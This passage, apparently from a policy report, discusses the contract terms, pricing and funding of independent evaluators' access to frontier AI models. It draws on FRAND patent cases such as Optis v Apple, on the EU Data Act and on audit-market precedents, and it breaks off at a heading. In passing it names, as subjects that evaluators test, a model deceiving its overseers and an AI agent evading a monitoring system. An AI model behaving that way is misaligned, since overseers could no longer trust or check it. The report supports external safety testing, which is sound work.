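The developer also needs a right to suspend access in an emergency, but the contract should limit it. The ten-day review in the EU's rules for cars would use up much of a 20-day evaluation. A better rule would require the developer to send its evidence to the independent security firm the day it suspends access, require a decision within two working days, and extend the evaluation by any time lost. The developer should suspend only the affected account or tool where that is enough.

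### Whether full weights should ever leave the developer

The argument for giving an evaluator its own copy of the weights is that the developer then cannot watch the tests, slow them down or secretly substitute another model. With a copy, the evaluator can also try more kinds of attack and repeat its tests later. Hurel and colleagues think that white-box access, which they define to include the weights, probably produces the most accurate risk assessments.

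However, each extra copy of a model's weights gives attackers another target. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. METR's incidents show that an organisation with specialised staff and careful rules can still leave a server open. Hurel and colleagues include environments that prevent export among their safeguards against theft, although they do not say outright whether weights should leave the developer's systems. An evaluator can read or alter weights in such an environment without taking them away.

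The argument against exporting model weights is stronger for a private evaluator. Hosted servers can provide most of the benefits of a separate copy if the contract protects the evaluator's privacy and speed, while a leak of a dangerous model would be permanent. A developer should therefore be able to refuse to export the weights of a closed frontier model as long as it offers a hosted environment where the evaluator can run the test it has described, but a developer that offers neither has refused access.

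A national institute with a highly secure facility might qualify for an exception. It would have to identify a test it could not run on the developer's servers, such as one involving classified information about weapons. The institute's security should be at least as strong as the developer's. The weights should stay on sealed machines for a fixed period, after which an independent expert should confirm their deletion.

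Developers often already share some control of their weights with cloud providers, which weakens the objection that the weights never leave their control. Amazon and Google, for example, host Anthropic's models in their data centres for their own cloud customers. An evaluator could ask for a locked environment with a provider that already hosts the model, where neither party could remove the weights or see the tests without the other's consent. Since the developer already trusts that provider with its weights, it would have to explain what additional risk the evaluator creates.

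## How courts and regulators set a FRAND price

Patent owners and manufacturers dispute the fee more than any other term. Courts usually ask what a willing owner and a willing manufacturer would have agreed. They estimate this from earlier licences, from the total cost of a standard's patents, or by reconstructing a negotiation. Telecoms regulators have instead added up the cost of providing a service. Courts and regulators didn't develop these methods for access to AI models, so applying them there is an inference.

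### Comparable licences

English courts most often set a FRAND price by looking at comparable licences, which are earlier agreements similar enough to serve as evidence of a fair price. The method resembles valuing a house from the sale prices of neighbouring houses. Oxera's *Reasserting the UK's FRAND framework* divides it into three questions: how similar each licence is, whether hold-up or hold-out distorted it, and how to convert its price.

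Suppose a court has to decide what a phone maker should pay patent owner A, and the phone maker already has a licence from owner B for patents in the same standard. B's licence is a good candidate for comparison because it involves the same manufacturer and products. The court would leave it out if B had threatened to cut off the phone maker's chips just before a launch, or if the phone maker had delayed for years until B needed money and accepted a poor offer.

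If the licence passes, the court "unpacks" it, turning the lump sum into a rate per phone. Say the phone maker paid B $60 million and also let B use patents worth $10 million, so B received $70 million. The deal covered 200 million phones already sold and another 400 million the phone maker expected to sell. The phone maker got a 10% discount for paying in advance on the future phones, so those 400 million count as 360 million. Dividing $70 million by 560 million gives 12.5 cents a phone.

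The last step is to adjust for the relative strength of the two portfolios. If B owns 2% of the patents essential to the standard and A owns 1%, A's rate is half of B's, or 6.25 cents. On 300 million phones, A would receive $18.75 million.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the phone maker had expected to sell 600 million more phones instead of 400 million more, B's rate would fall from 12.5 cents to about 9.5 cents. The contract may not record what the parties expected. Counting patents also gives a trivial invention the same weight as a vital one, unless the court adjusts for quality.

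A court must also choose between a fixed sum per phone and a percentage of the phone's price. A royalty of 0.1% comes to $1 on a $1,000 phone and 12.5 cents on a $125 phone, while a fixed sum is the same on both. English law accepts either form as FRAND, according to Bristows' *Stop press UK Court of Appeal overturns and re decides FRAND royalty*.

The comparable-licences method depends on seeing other people's contracts. A court can order a patent owner to disclose its confidential licences, but an evaluator negotiating with a developer has no such power. The method would be of little use for model access unless developers had to disclose their existing evaluator contracts, at least to whoever decides the dispute.

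### Top-down

A court can also start from the total a manufacturer should pay for all the patents in a standard and give each owner its share. The best-known example is *TCL v. Ericsson*, which a federal court in California decided in 2017. TCL, a Chinese phone maker, and Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, could not agree on a licence for Ericsson's patents.

The court took the total from public statements Ericsson made while the industry was still choosing between 4G and a rival technology, before manufacturers depended on Ericsson's patents. From these statements the court derived two possible totals for 4G, 6% and 10% of a phone's price. It then estimated that there were about 1,480 essential inventions for 4G phones and that Ericsson owned about 70 of them, or 4.7%, on the lower count. Multiplying the two totals by 4.7% gives royalties of 0.28% and 0.47%. After also looking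 at comparable licences, the court set a rate of 0.45% for 4G phones sold in the United States, which is 90 cents on a $200 phone.

This method prevents royalties from adding up to a ruinous sum, because every owner takes a share of the same total. However, someone has to set that total, and raising it from 6% to 10% increases every owner's royalty by two-thirds. Owners also argue over how many patents are essential, since many that they declare to standards bodies turn out not to be.

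An appeals court vacated the decision in 2019 because the judge had ordered TCL to pay about $16 million for its past unlicensed sales without a jury deciding the matter. The appeals court regarded this payment as compensation for infringement, which gave Ericsson a constitutional right to a jury. It did not rule on whether the top-down method was sound.

### The hypothetical negotiation

In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, the trial judge tried to work out what the two companies would have agreed to if both had taken the FRAND promise seriously. In 2010, Motorola had asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of every product that used its Wi-Fi patents, and another 2.25% for its video patents. On a $300 Xbox, each demand came to $6.75.

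American courts had long used a list of 15 factors to imagine such negotiations in ordinary patent cases. Judge James Robart adapted the list in 2013. He asked how much Motorola's patents contributed to each standard, and how much the standard contributed to the Xbox. He also assumed that Microsoft would have considered that many other patent owners would want royalties too.

For Wi-Fi, the judge set the rate at 3.471 cents a console, the average of three indicators. A patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together for one fee, suggested 6.114 cents. Evidence from a chipmaker suggested 3 to 4 cents, of which he took the midpoint, 3.5. A valuation that consultants had prepared for Motorola suggested 0.8 cents.

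For video, he estimated that Motorola would have earned 0.185 cents a console if it had joined the relevant pool. A pool member can also use the other members' patents, and he valued this at twice the royalty, or 0.37 cents. The total was 0.555 cents a console.

Motorola's demand on a $300 console was therefore about 194 times the Wi-Fi rate and more than 1,200 times the video rate. An appeals court upheld the rates in 2015. An opening demand may be only a bargaining position, but a gap this wide suggests courts and evaluators should treat a provider's asking price as very weak evidence of value.

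### Regulated cost

Telecoms regulators often set rates without relying on a market price. The American statute at issue in *Trinko* required cost-based rates for rivals' use of local phone networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose a version of long-run incremental cost, which is the extra cost of providing a service over a period long enough to replace the equipment. It counted what an efficient company would spend using the best technology available, even if the actual network was older and more expensive. It also allowed a normal profit and a reasonable share of overheads.

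Suppose an efficient company could build a phone line today for $600, the line would last 15 years, and investors need a 10% annual return. Recovering the $600 with that return takes about $79 a year. Adding $41 for maintenance and overheads gives $120 a year, so the rival pays $10 a month. If the phone company had actually spent $1,000 on the line, a price based on its past spending would be about $14 a month.

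The phone companies wanted to recover what they had actually spent. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the word "cost" in the statute was broad enough to allow the FCC's method. A price based on past spending would have made rivals pay for the phone companies' old mistakes as well as their sound investments.

Pricing at incremental cost works well for things the provider can meter, such as staff time and computing, but badly for patents. Granting one more licence costs a patent owner almost nothing, so the price would be near zero and would not reward the research.

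### *Optis v. Apple*: $56 million or $502 million

Optis, an American patent-licensing company, sued Apple in London in February 2019 over patents used in 4G. The courts found six of the seven disputed patents essential and infringed, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary for *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. Apple then committed to taking whatever licence the English courts set. Those courts have been able to fix worldwide FRAND terms since *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* in 2020. Optis had claimed as much as $7.4 billion, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case* (2025).

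The trial over the price ran, with breaks, from June to October 2022. The judge, Marcus Smith, rejected the evidence of both sides' expert accountants. Solicitors Journal's *Optis v Apple* explains that he instead worked from an average of 19 licences, 18 of them Apple's. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Some Thoughts on Optis v. Apple* (2023) infers from his figures that all the relevant patents would cost Apple about $1.35 billion a year.

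He then worked out Optis's share. IPWatchdog's *As Apple/Optis Case Progresses in UK* (2023) reports that Optis owned 135 of 22,000 patent families (a family is the set of patents that cover one invention in different countries). That is 0.61%, but Apple needed only some of them, which reduced the share to 0.38%. That share of $1.35 billion is $5.13 million a year. Apple had to pay for six past years ($30.78 million) and five future ones ($25.65 million), a total of $56.43 million before interest.

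In May 2025, the Court of Appeal replaced that figure with one almost nine times as high. It went back to comparable licences, chose those it thought best, unpacked them into rates per device and scaled them to the same 0.38% share. Wolters Kluwer's *Back to First Principles* describes this as restoring comparables to the centre of English FRAND law. The court applied the resulting rate of 15 cents a device to sales from 2013 to 2027, with a 10% discount for future sales. That came to $502 million before interest, or about $33 million for each cent of the rate.

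Apple objected to the total that this rate implies. If 0.38% of the patents cost 15 cents a device, all of them would cost about $40, as Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) points out. In its written argument, Apple compared this with basic phones that sell for about $125, so nearly a third of the price would go on 4G patents alone. The trial judge's $1.35 billion a year comes to less than $7 for each of the more than 200 million iPhones that Apple sells annually. The two courts used the same share of the patents, so they disagreed almost entirely about which earlier deals to trust.

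On 2 December 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously set aside both figures and sent the case back to the High Court, where a different judge will set the price. Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) reports that Lord Leggatt called the outcome "unappealing".

### Which licences the Supreme Court would trust

The judgment's most useful passages for a drafter concern bad comparables, and Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court's Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026) quotes them at length. Most of Optis's licensees were small companies, and Optis had been able to put heavy pressure on them. The trial judge had also found that Optis made these deals to create comparables for the lawsuit. If every patent owner had charged the same rates, no phone maker could have stayed in business.

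The Court of Appeal had made an exception for Optis's licence to Google, on which it had partly based its figure of 15 cents. The trial judge had also considered trusting that licence, on the theory that a company as large as Google can look after itself. The Supreme Court disagreed. Google sells few phones compared with Apple, so it had less to gain from fighting. Suppose a fair licence would have cost Google $20 million, Optis asked for $30 million, and a lawsuit would have cost $15 million. Google would have done better to overpay by $10 million than to go to court, so a large company's agreement to a price is poor evidence that the price was fair.

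Apple's own licences had problems too. Qualcomm obtained one by refusing to supply 5G chips for iPhones that were about to go on sale. The trial judge recognised that this price was not FRAND, but he replaced it with an arbitrary figure, which he included in his average. In most of the other deals, Apple had more bargaining power. It insisted on negotiating patent by patent, and it wanted to calculate royalties from the price of the smallest component that used the invention and to leave out the value of the standard to the phone maker. On a 1% royalty, for example, starting from a $20 chip instead of an $800 phone cuts the payment from $8 to 20 cents. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to think these tactics did not push prices below a FRAND level.

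He hoped that averaging would cancel out the distortions. The Supreme Court said that averaging reduces random variation but cannot turn unsuitable deals into good evidence. For example, three sound licences at 4, 5 and 6 cents average 5 cents. Adding one at 40 cents, extracted under threat, raises the average to 13.75 cents, and there may be no equally large error in the other direction to offset it.

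Bergmann (2026), in *Patentstreit mit Optis*, reports that the closest comparables are Apple's licences with Ericsson, InterDigital and Nokia. The new judge has been instructed to set the rate at or between the values these licences imply, although it could go above the highest because Apple dragged out the negotiations. If several rates would be equally fair, the judge should choose the middle of the range. The Court of Appeal had held that the patent owner was entitled to the top. With a range of 4 to 8 cents, the difference between the middle and the top would be worth about $67 million to Optis.

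The Supreme Court also considered how far back the payments should go. English law normally gives a claimant six years to sue, and the Court of Appeal had ignored that limit when setting FRAND terms. The Supreme Court held that the limit can matter, but this did not help Apple because Optis had raised its claims in early 2017, soon enough to cover sales from 2013.

By analogy, a developer's contract with a small evaluator that depends on its goodwill would be poor evidence of fair terms. A developer could also sign a deal with a friendly evaluator mainly to show it to later applicants, much as Optis did with its licensees. The point about Google applies to a well-funded national institute, which might accept a bad clause because arguing would take up weeks it needs for testing. Anyone comparing access contracts should therefore ask how each one came about before looking at its price.

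### A method that neither side had seen

The trial judge's procedure was as serious a problem as his arithmetic. Neither the parties nor their experts knew of his valuation method until they read the draft judgment, according to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). They had spent the trial arguing about other methods, so nobody had tested his with evidence or cross-examination. He later corrected mathematical errors but kept using some numbers that he accepted had no rational support. The Supreme Court said that the judge "had set up the valuation task to fail" and called the late disclosure a serious error.

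Courts may still depart from what the parties propose. Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026) notes that the Court of Appeal was entitled to discard the trial judge's figure and calculate its own. An appeal court may do so if it has all the material it needs and no good reason to hear more evidence. The Court of Appeal erred in its choice of evidence.

An access contract that sends price disputes to an arbitrator should let the arbitrator reject both sides' figures. But it should also require the arbitrator to circulate any new method, with the numbers, and allow a few days for comments before deciding, since a week's delay at that stage is much better than starting again.

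Courts can also reject whole categories of comparable licences, as the High Court did in *Samsung v. ZTE* earlier in 2026. Optis cited that decision in its written argument to the Supreme Court. There are far fewer past agreements for model access than for mobile phones, so an arbitrator might well find none that is usable. A contract that relies on comparables therefore needs a second way to set the price, and metered cost is the obvious candidate.

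### Google's search data

The European Union is applying FRAND terms to access to search data, which is closer to model access than a patent licence is. Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act requires Google to share this data with rival search engines on FRAND terms. The data covers what people searched for, which results they saw and which ones they clicked. Google must anonymise personal data before sharing it. The Act sets neither a price nor a method for calculating one.

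Google's first offer showed that price is only part of the difficulty. It limited the data to searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that this left out about 99% of distinct searches, including the rare ones that a small competitor most needs to learn from. Such a dataset would be poor value even at a low price per search. But rare searches are the most likely to identify a person, so Google had a real privacy reason for some filtering.

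On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do. The proceedings cover which data Google has to share, how it should anonymise the data, the conditions of access, and whether providers of AI chatbots qualify as search engines. The Act required the Commission to send Google preliminary findings within three months, invite comments from others, and reach a binding decision within six months. A drafter who wants to borrow from the measures would need to check their current status.

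An advantage of this procedure over litigation is that one authority can set the content of access, the safeguards and the price together. A developer could comply with a price cap by supplying less, so any price for model access should be tied to a fixed schedule of what the developer must provide.

### Cost, delay and spread

| Case | Lawsuit began | First price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
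| *Microsoft v. Motorola* | 2010 | 3.471 cents (Wi-Fi) and 0.555 cents (video) per Xbox, 2013 | Upheld in 2015 |
| *TCL v. Ericsson* | 2014 | 0.45% of the price of a 4G phone sold in the US, 2017 | Vacated in 2019 |
| *Optis v. Apple* | 2019 | $56.43 million, 2023 | Raised to $502 million in 2025; both figures set aside in 2026 |

Only one of these three prices survived an appeal, and that appeal was decided almost five years after the first lawsuit. Nearly eight years after Optis sued Apple, the two companies still have no price for a licence that covers sales back to 2013. They went through six trials in England before the appeals, as the UK Supreme Court's *Optis v Apple SFI* shows, and another hearing is still to come.

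The two companies also fought in Texas over Optis's American patents. One jury awarded Optis $506 million and a second awarded $300 million, but courts later overturned both awards. In February 2026, a third jury found that Apple had not infringed (ip fray, *Apple's Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court*, 2026). The Texas awards were damages for particular patents, so they do not measure the same thing as the English figures, but the results suggest that such wide variation is not limited to one judge or country.

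Cases that reach judgment are the hardest ones, and most licences are agreed without going to court. The methods may therefore guide private bargaining better than these results suggest. If both sides expect a court to set a price between 4 and 8 cents, they have good reason to settle near 6. But this works only when past rulings have narrowed the range, and no court or regulator has yet priced an evaluator's access to a model.

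Evaluators could not find out in the same way, because six trials would cost far more than a basic audit and the model would be obsolete long before the judgment. Regulated cost has an advantage because a regulator or standards body can calculate the rate once and publish it before any dispute begins. The FCC's method took almost six years to get through the courts, but state regulators were already using it during the litigation to set prices that rivals could look up.

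## Deciding what evaluators pay and who pays them

Two payments in an access contract are easily confused. The access charge covers the developer's computing, its engineers' time and any secure room, while the evaluator's fee pays the evaluator's staff. They need separate rules because an evaluator with free access may still be unable to pay its researchers, and a generous fee may make it too dependent on the company that pays it.

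### Why the charge should follow cost

Comparable licences are a poor basis for setting a fair price, because few access contracts exist and evaluators signed them while they depended on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that make the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator cannot show another what it paid. The few public prices are mostly zero, but free access is weak evidence of a fair price if the developer can withdraw it.

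Basing the price on value also makes little sense. A phone maker earns money from a patented invention and can give the patent owner a share. But suppose an evaluator finds a flaw, and fixing it prevents $50 million of harm. The public and the developer benefit, while the evaluator earns nothing from the discovery. Charging the evaluator even 1% of that value would cost it $500,000.

That leaves the developer's cost, which an accountant can check without putting a value on safety.

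### Article 9 of the EU Data Act

The European Union already has a cost rule of this kind in its Data Act, which mainly covers data from connected products. If a farmer asks a tractor maker to send the tractor's data to an independent repair firm, the maker must supply it on FRAND terms. Article 9 lets the maker charge the firm a reasonable and non-discriminatory sum, which may include a margin above cost. The maker may charge small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organisations no more than the cost of making the data available, which includes formatting, transmission and storage. A small firm loses this protection if it has close ownership ties to a larger one. The maker must also explain its calculation in enough detail for the recipient to check it.

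Article 9 applies only where EU or national law already obliges one business to give data to another, so evaluators cannot use it to demand cheap access to a model. Applying it to them by analogy is an inference, but the analogy is closer than the one with patents. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) explain that a manufacturer can use a patented invention without the owner's help, so the owner usually has to sue, whereas a firm that needs data has to sue because it can do nothing until the holder cooperates. Evaluators are in the same position as that firm because they need the developer's cooperation to get access to the model.

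The European Commission invited comments on the draft in February (*Data Act*, 2026) and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The Act may also change, since the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed a position in October on streamlining the EU's data rules. A drafter should therefore check the current text before copying it.

Under the draft guidelines, a data holder may charge only for extra costs that a request causes, and those costs must be objective, measurable and proportionate. It may not pass on sunk costs or ordinary business expenses. By analogy, a developer could charge an evaluator for the computing the evaluator uses, but not for a share of the model's training cost, which might have been $1 billion.

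The draft treats security costs similarly. A data holder pays for the general protection of its trade secrets, but may charge for measures that a particular recipient makes necessary, such as special access controls or an audit of the recipient's safeguards. A developer would therefore pay for limits on how fast data can leave its servers, which it needs anyway, but could charge for an isolated test environment built for one evaluator.

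Shared set-up costs are harder to allocate. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 on a fine-tuning interface for evaluators and expects ten of them to use it. The draft would let it charge a large accounting firm a tenth, or $50,000, but small firms and non-profits would pay nothing. If eight of the ten were non-profits, the developer would have to absorb $400,000, which is a burden, though a small one for a company that spends billions on computing.

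The draft lets the margin depend on whether the recipient's use will compete with, replace or interfere with the data holder's activities. Copying this provision unchanged would be dangerous, because a developer could argue that a critical safety report interferes with its sales and charge more to the evaluators most likely to write one. An access contract should state that neither the evaluator's findings nor their effect on the developer's reputation may change the price.

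The developer may not want to reveal its computing costs, which would interest its rivals. The draft suggests giving the recipient cost categories or ranges, and using an independent auditor if these are not enough. The Data Act also provides for certified bodies to settle disputes within 90 days, but that is too long for a 20-day evaluation. An access contract could let the evaluator start work at once, pay the amount it accepts, and settle the rest later.

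### What developers charge and pay now

OpenAI's policy is to offer all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits or other help with the cost of using its models. OpenAI says payment never depends on an assessment's results. Some assessors decline the money. Transluce did so for its pilot, though OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace.

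METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. But it uses free tokens from developers, and the $600,000 of credits stolen in March suggests how much such support can be worth.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that the cost of robust research was an unfair barrier for some researchers. A few developers subsidised API access, and Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that the whole industry do so. They also found that developers controlled who got into their access programmes and could therefore favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

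Granting discounts case by case gives a developer some influence over what evaluators study. Barnes, who founded METR, acknowledges this problem there in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, listing free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. A published right to free or low-cost access would reduce the problem, because evaluators that qualified would not owe the developer a favour.

Payment in credits also makes it hard to tell how much a developer has contributed. For example, a developer could spend $60,000 to provide computing that sells for $180,000, then announce a contribution of $180,000. An evaluator should disclose the list price of any credits it receives, because that is what it would have to pay if the developer withdrew them.

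### One evaluation at three prices

Suppose an evaluator has 20 days to find out whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes ten copies of the model and sends them two million requests in total. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | List price | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and requests | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Ten days of an engineer's time | $30,000 | $12,000 |
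| Isolated test environment | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $80,000 |

Three qualified organisations want to run the test. After staff costs, a university group has $60,000 for access, a non-profit has $150,000, and a commercial auditor has $400,000 from a client.

At list price, only the commercial auditor can take part. Every customer pays the same price, but it shuts out the non-profit and the university group, which have no client to satisfy. At incremental cost, the non-profit can take part with $70,000 left over. The university group is still $20,000 short, so even a price that earns the developer no profit can shut out a competent evaluator.

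If the price is zero, all three evaluators can afford the test, and the developer pays $240,000. The commercial auditor receives a subsidy it does not need. Free access also gives evaluators little reason to limit their requests, so a team that could answer its question with 500,000 might send two million. If the developer has to bear these costs, it may also look for reasons to admit fewer evaluators.

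A developer short of computing might object that the table understates its cost because it leaves out the $180,000 that customers might have paid for the same computing. The objection has some force, but the draft guidelines define costs as extra expenses and do not mention lost sales. The developer could reduce the loss by running the evaluator's training jobs at night, when fewer customers use its servers. Any delay this causes should not count against the evaluator's 20 days.

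The charge should probably depend on the type of evaluator. Non-profit and university evaluators would get the agreed schedule of access free and pay incremental cost for anything beyond it. Small commercial evaluators would pay incremental cost for all access. Large commercial firms could pay a modest margin above that, which they would pass on to their clients. This is more generous to non-profits than Article 9, which lets a data holder recover its costs even from them. But the Act does not require anyone to charge, and the EU code of practice already expects signatories to give some evaluators free access after release.

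### When the developer pays the evaluator

Access often costs less than labour. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of skilled work. At a hypothetical $20,000 per person-month, the labour would cost $480,000, six times the incremental cost of access in the example.

The simplest solution is for the developer to pay, since its product creates the need for testing. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results prevents bonuses for favorable results, but the evaluator will still want to be hired again. An evaluator that tests four of a developer's models a year at $500,000 each could lose $2 million a year by offending that developer.

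The Federation of American Scientists compares AI evaluation with financial audit, in which an independent board accredits auditors under government oversight. The United States created that board after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work. Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors chooses it. For AI, a similar rule would stop an evaluator from selling monitoring software to a developer it assesses, and would take the hiring decision away from the executives who want to launch the model.

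Customers and insurers could also press developers to choose strict auditors. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports Miles Brundage's suggestion that large businesses might demand audits before buying a model and insurers might require them before writing a policy. Both lose money if a model fails, so they have some reason to want an honest report. But a bank that buys a customer-service model cares mostly about whether it works, and an insurer's loss is capped by the policy. Neither would bear most of the harm if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

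The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A Fortune (2026) article praised the bill for creating a market for this work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by supporters of the general model, describes a competitive market that AI companies would opt into in return for a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition should lower prices and attract new firms. But if developers choose among the licensed firms, the firms may also compete by being lenient, so the regulator would have to be willing to revoke licences.

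### A levy and a common pool

If several developers paid into one fund, an evaluator's income would not depend on any single developer. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security. The precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran independently at first.

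A levy on developers to pay for audits need not be large. If frontier developers together earned $40 billion a year (a made-up figure), a levy of 0.05% would raise $20 million. That would pay for 33 basic audits at $600,000 each, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance. Deeper audits would cost much more.

The main objection to a voluntary pool is that it rewards companies that stay out, because they save the money and still benefit if testing makes the public trust AI. Contributors can also jointly threaten to stop paying, which would give them more power over evaluators than any one of them had alone. A compulsory levy solves both problems but needs legislation. Independent management reduces the antitrust risk, provided that the pool's managers, rather than the developers collectively, decide what evaluators earn.

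### Governments and donors

A government can pay evaluators from taxes, or employ its own as Britain does. It can fund work that no customer would buy, and it does not need developers' fees. But its priorities can change after an election, and it may have reasons to withhold the results. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against American agencies and criticism that they have revealed very little about how they test frontier models. The allegation that this secrecy could hide corruption is unproven, but the complaint about transparency does not depend on it. Public grants should therefore guarantee evaluators the right to publish their methods and conclusions, with narrow exceptions for security.

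Donor funding keeps an evaluator independent of developers and governments, but there may not be enough of it. Barnes describes recruitment as METR's central constraint and says that fundraising limits hiring, especially because pay at AI companies has risen so steeply. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore lose its best researchers to them.

Donor funding can also be concentrated. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the research non-profit received $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, after a separate $600,000 for computing in July. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of donors as a way to protect METR's independence, though this works only if no single gift is too large to lose.

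Organisations disagree about whether to accept donations from developers' employees. METR once accepted them, but not from senior decision-makers, and kept the total below half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote outside audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from such employees. The Decoder reports Brundage as saying that these donors want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but many also own shares in their employer, so METR's current rule is safer for an organisation that assesses those employers.

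### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation's proposal of September 2026 would change who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays. Developers would opt into a fee that funds a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, support new firms, and assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers would not choose their auditors, an auditor could give a developer bad news without risking its next job.

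Pollution audits provide good evidence for assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a central pool. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. The results also may not fully carry over to AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model would deceive its overseers.

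The clearinghouse's weak point is its dependence on the federal government. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced agencies' independence and expertise and exposed them to more partisan influence. It therefore wants private auditors to do the technical work, but an administration that controlled accreditation could still exclude auditors it disliked. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's board and published reasons for each refusal to accredit an auditor would help, though a determined president might undo them.

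Like a voluntary pool, the opt-in fee is least likely to attract the developers that most need a strict audit. A state could give them a reason to join. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028 and could accept only auditors that a clearinghouse has assigned.

Developers and evaluators could copy the most useful part of the proposal without waiting for Congress. A developer could pay a year's evaluation budget in advance to an independent trustee, who would choose from a list of qualified evaluators and pay each a fixed fee when it delivered its report. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a security problem, but it could not take the money back if it disliked the findings.

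## Testing whether the terms discriminate

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host Apollo Research for four months and Transluce for six weeks. These terms differ, but they are not necessarily discriminatory. Courts and regulators have several tests for discrimination, some much stricter than others. They developed these tests for patents, television fees, phone lines and data, so applying them to evaluators is an inference.

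### Whether everyone can claim the best terms

Unwired Planet, a patent-licensing company, sued Huawei in London in 2014 over mobile phone patents it had bought from Ericsson. In 2016, before the trial over the price, Unwired Planet licensed the patents to Samsung at rates well below those the judge later set for Huawei. Huawei argued that a non-discriminatory licence had to match Samsung's. Lawyers call this a "hard-edged" duty because it would entitle each manufacturer to the best terms any similar manufacturer had obtained.

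The UK Supreme Court rejected Huawei's argument in 2020, reading "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" as a single obligation. The patent owner must offer terms that are open to any manufacturer and reflect the value of the patents, without adjusting them to the characteristics of each customer. An owner that does so meets the obligation even if another licensee pays less. ETSI had also considered and rejected a requirement that owners extend their best terms to every licensee.

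The court added that an owner can have good commercial reasons to license its patents cheaply. The first licence brings in money and shows other manufacturers that the patents are worth paying for, so the first customer may get a discount. An owner in financial trouble may accept a low price to survive, as Unwired Planet did with Samsung. Suppose the fair royalty is 10 cents a phone and a desperate owner accepts 4 cents from one manufacturer. The next manufacturer still owes 10 cents. If the owner asks for 15 cents, that manufacturer can object that this exceeds the fair royalty, but it cannot demand the 4-cent rate.

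A strict duty not to discriminate would discourage developers from giving any one evaluator deeper access. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have wanted to restore trust by giving one evaluator exceptionally deep access. If 40 other evaluators could then have demanded the same, OpenAI would probably have given the first one less.

But the Supreme Court could tolerate Samsung's discount because the trial judge had worked out a fair price for everyone else. Nobody has worked out equivalent terms for evaluators. Without a minimum, a developer could give its favourite evaluator excellent terms, give the rest almost nothing, and call the favourite's terms a special case. A drafter who follows the Supreme Court should therefore set a minimum first, such as the access schedule and the 20 business days in the EU code, and then let the developer exceed it.

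### Which evaluators are comparable

In *TCL v. Ericsson*, the judge compared the terms Ericsson offered TCL with those of "similarly situated" companies. Ericsson wanted to exclude Apple and Samsung, whose businesses were much larger than TCL's. The judge included them, together with Huawei, LG, HTC and ZTE, because they all sold phones around the world and needed much the same licence. He excluded companies that sold mainly in one country, such as India's Karbonn. He considered a company's geographic reach, the licences it needed and whether it sold a reasonable number of phones, but disregarded its brand, its overall financial success and its phones' operating system. He also rejected Ericsson's argument that discrimination matters only if it holds back the standard. An appeals court vacated the decision over the jury issue, so his approach is a useful example but not a precedent.

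For evaluators, the relevant characteristics would be the task, the material it requires and the security the evaluator can provide. Fame, budget, opinions and past findings should not count. METR and a little-known university group that both want to test whether an AI agent can evade a monitoring system would be similarly situated if the group can meet the security conditions for that work.

A developer could defeat this test by describing each task so narrowly that no two evaluators are comparable. Comparing contracts term by term would prevent this. An evaluator who studies deception and one who studies biological weapons may need different models, but that difference in subject rarely explains why only one of them is allowed to interview staff alone.

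### Competitive disadvantage

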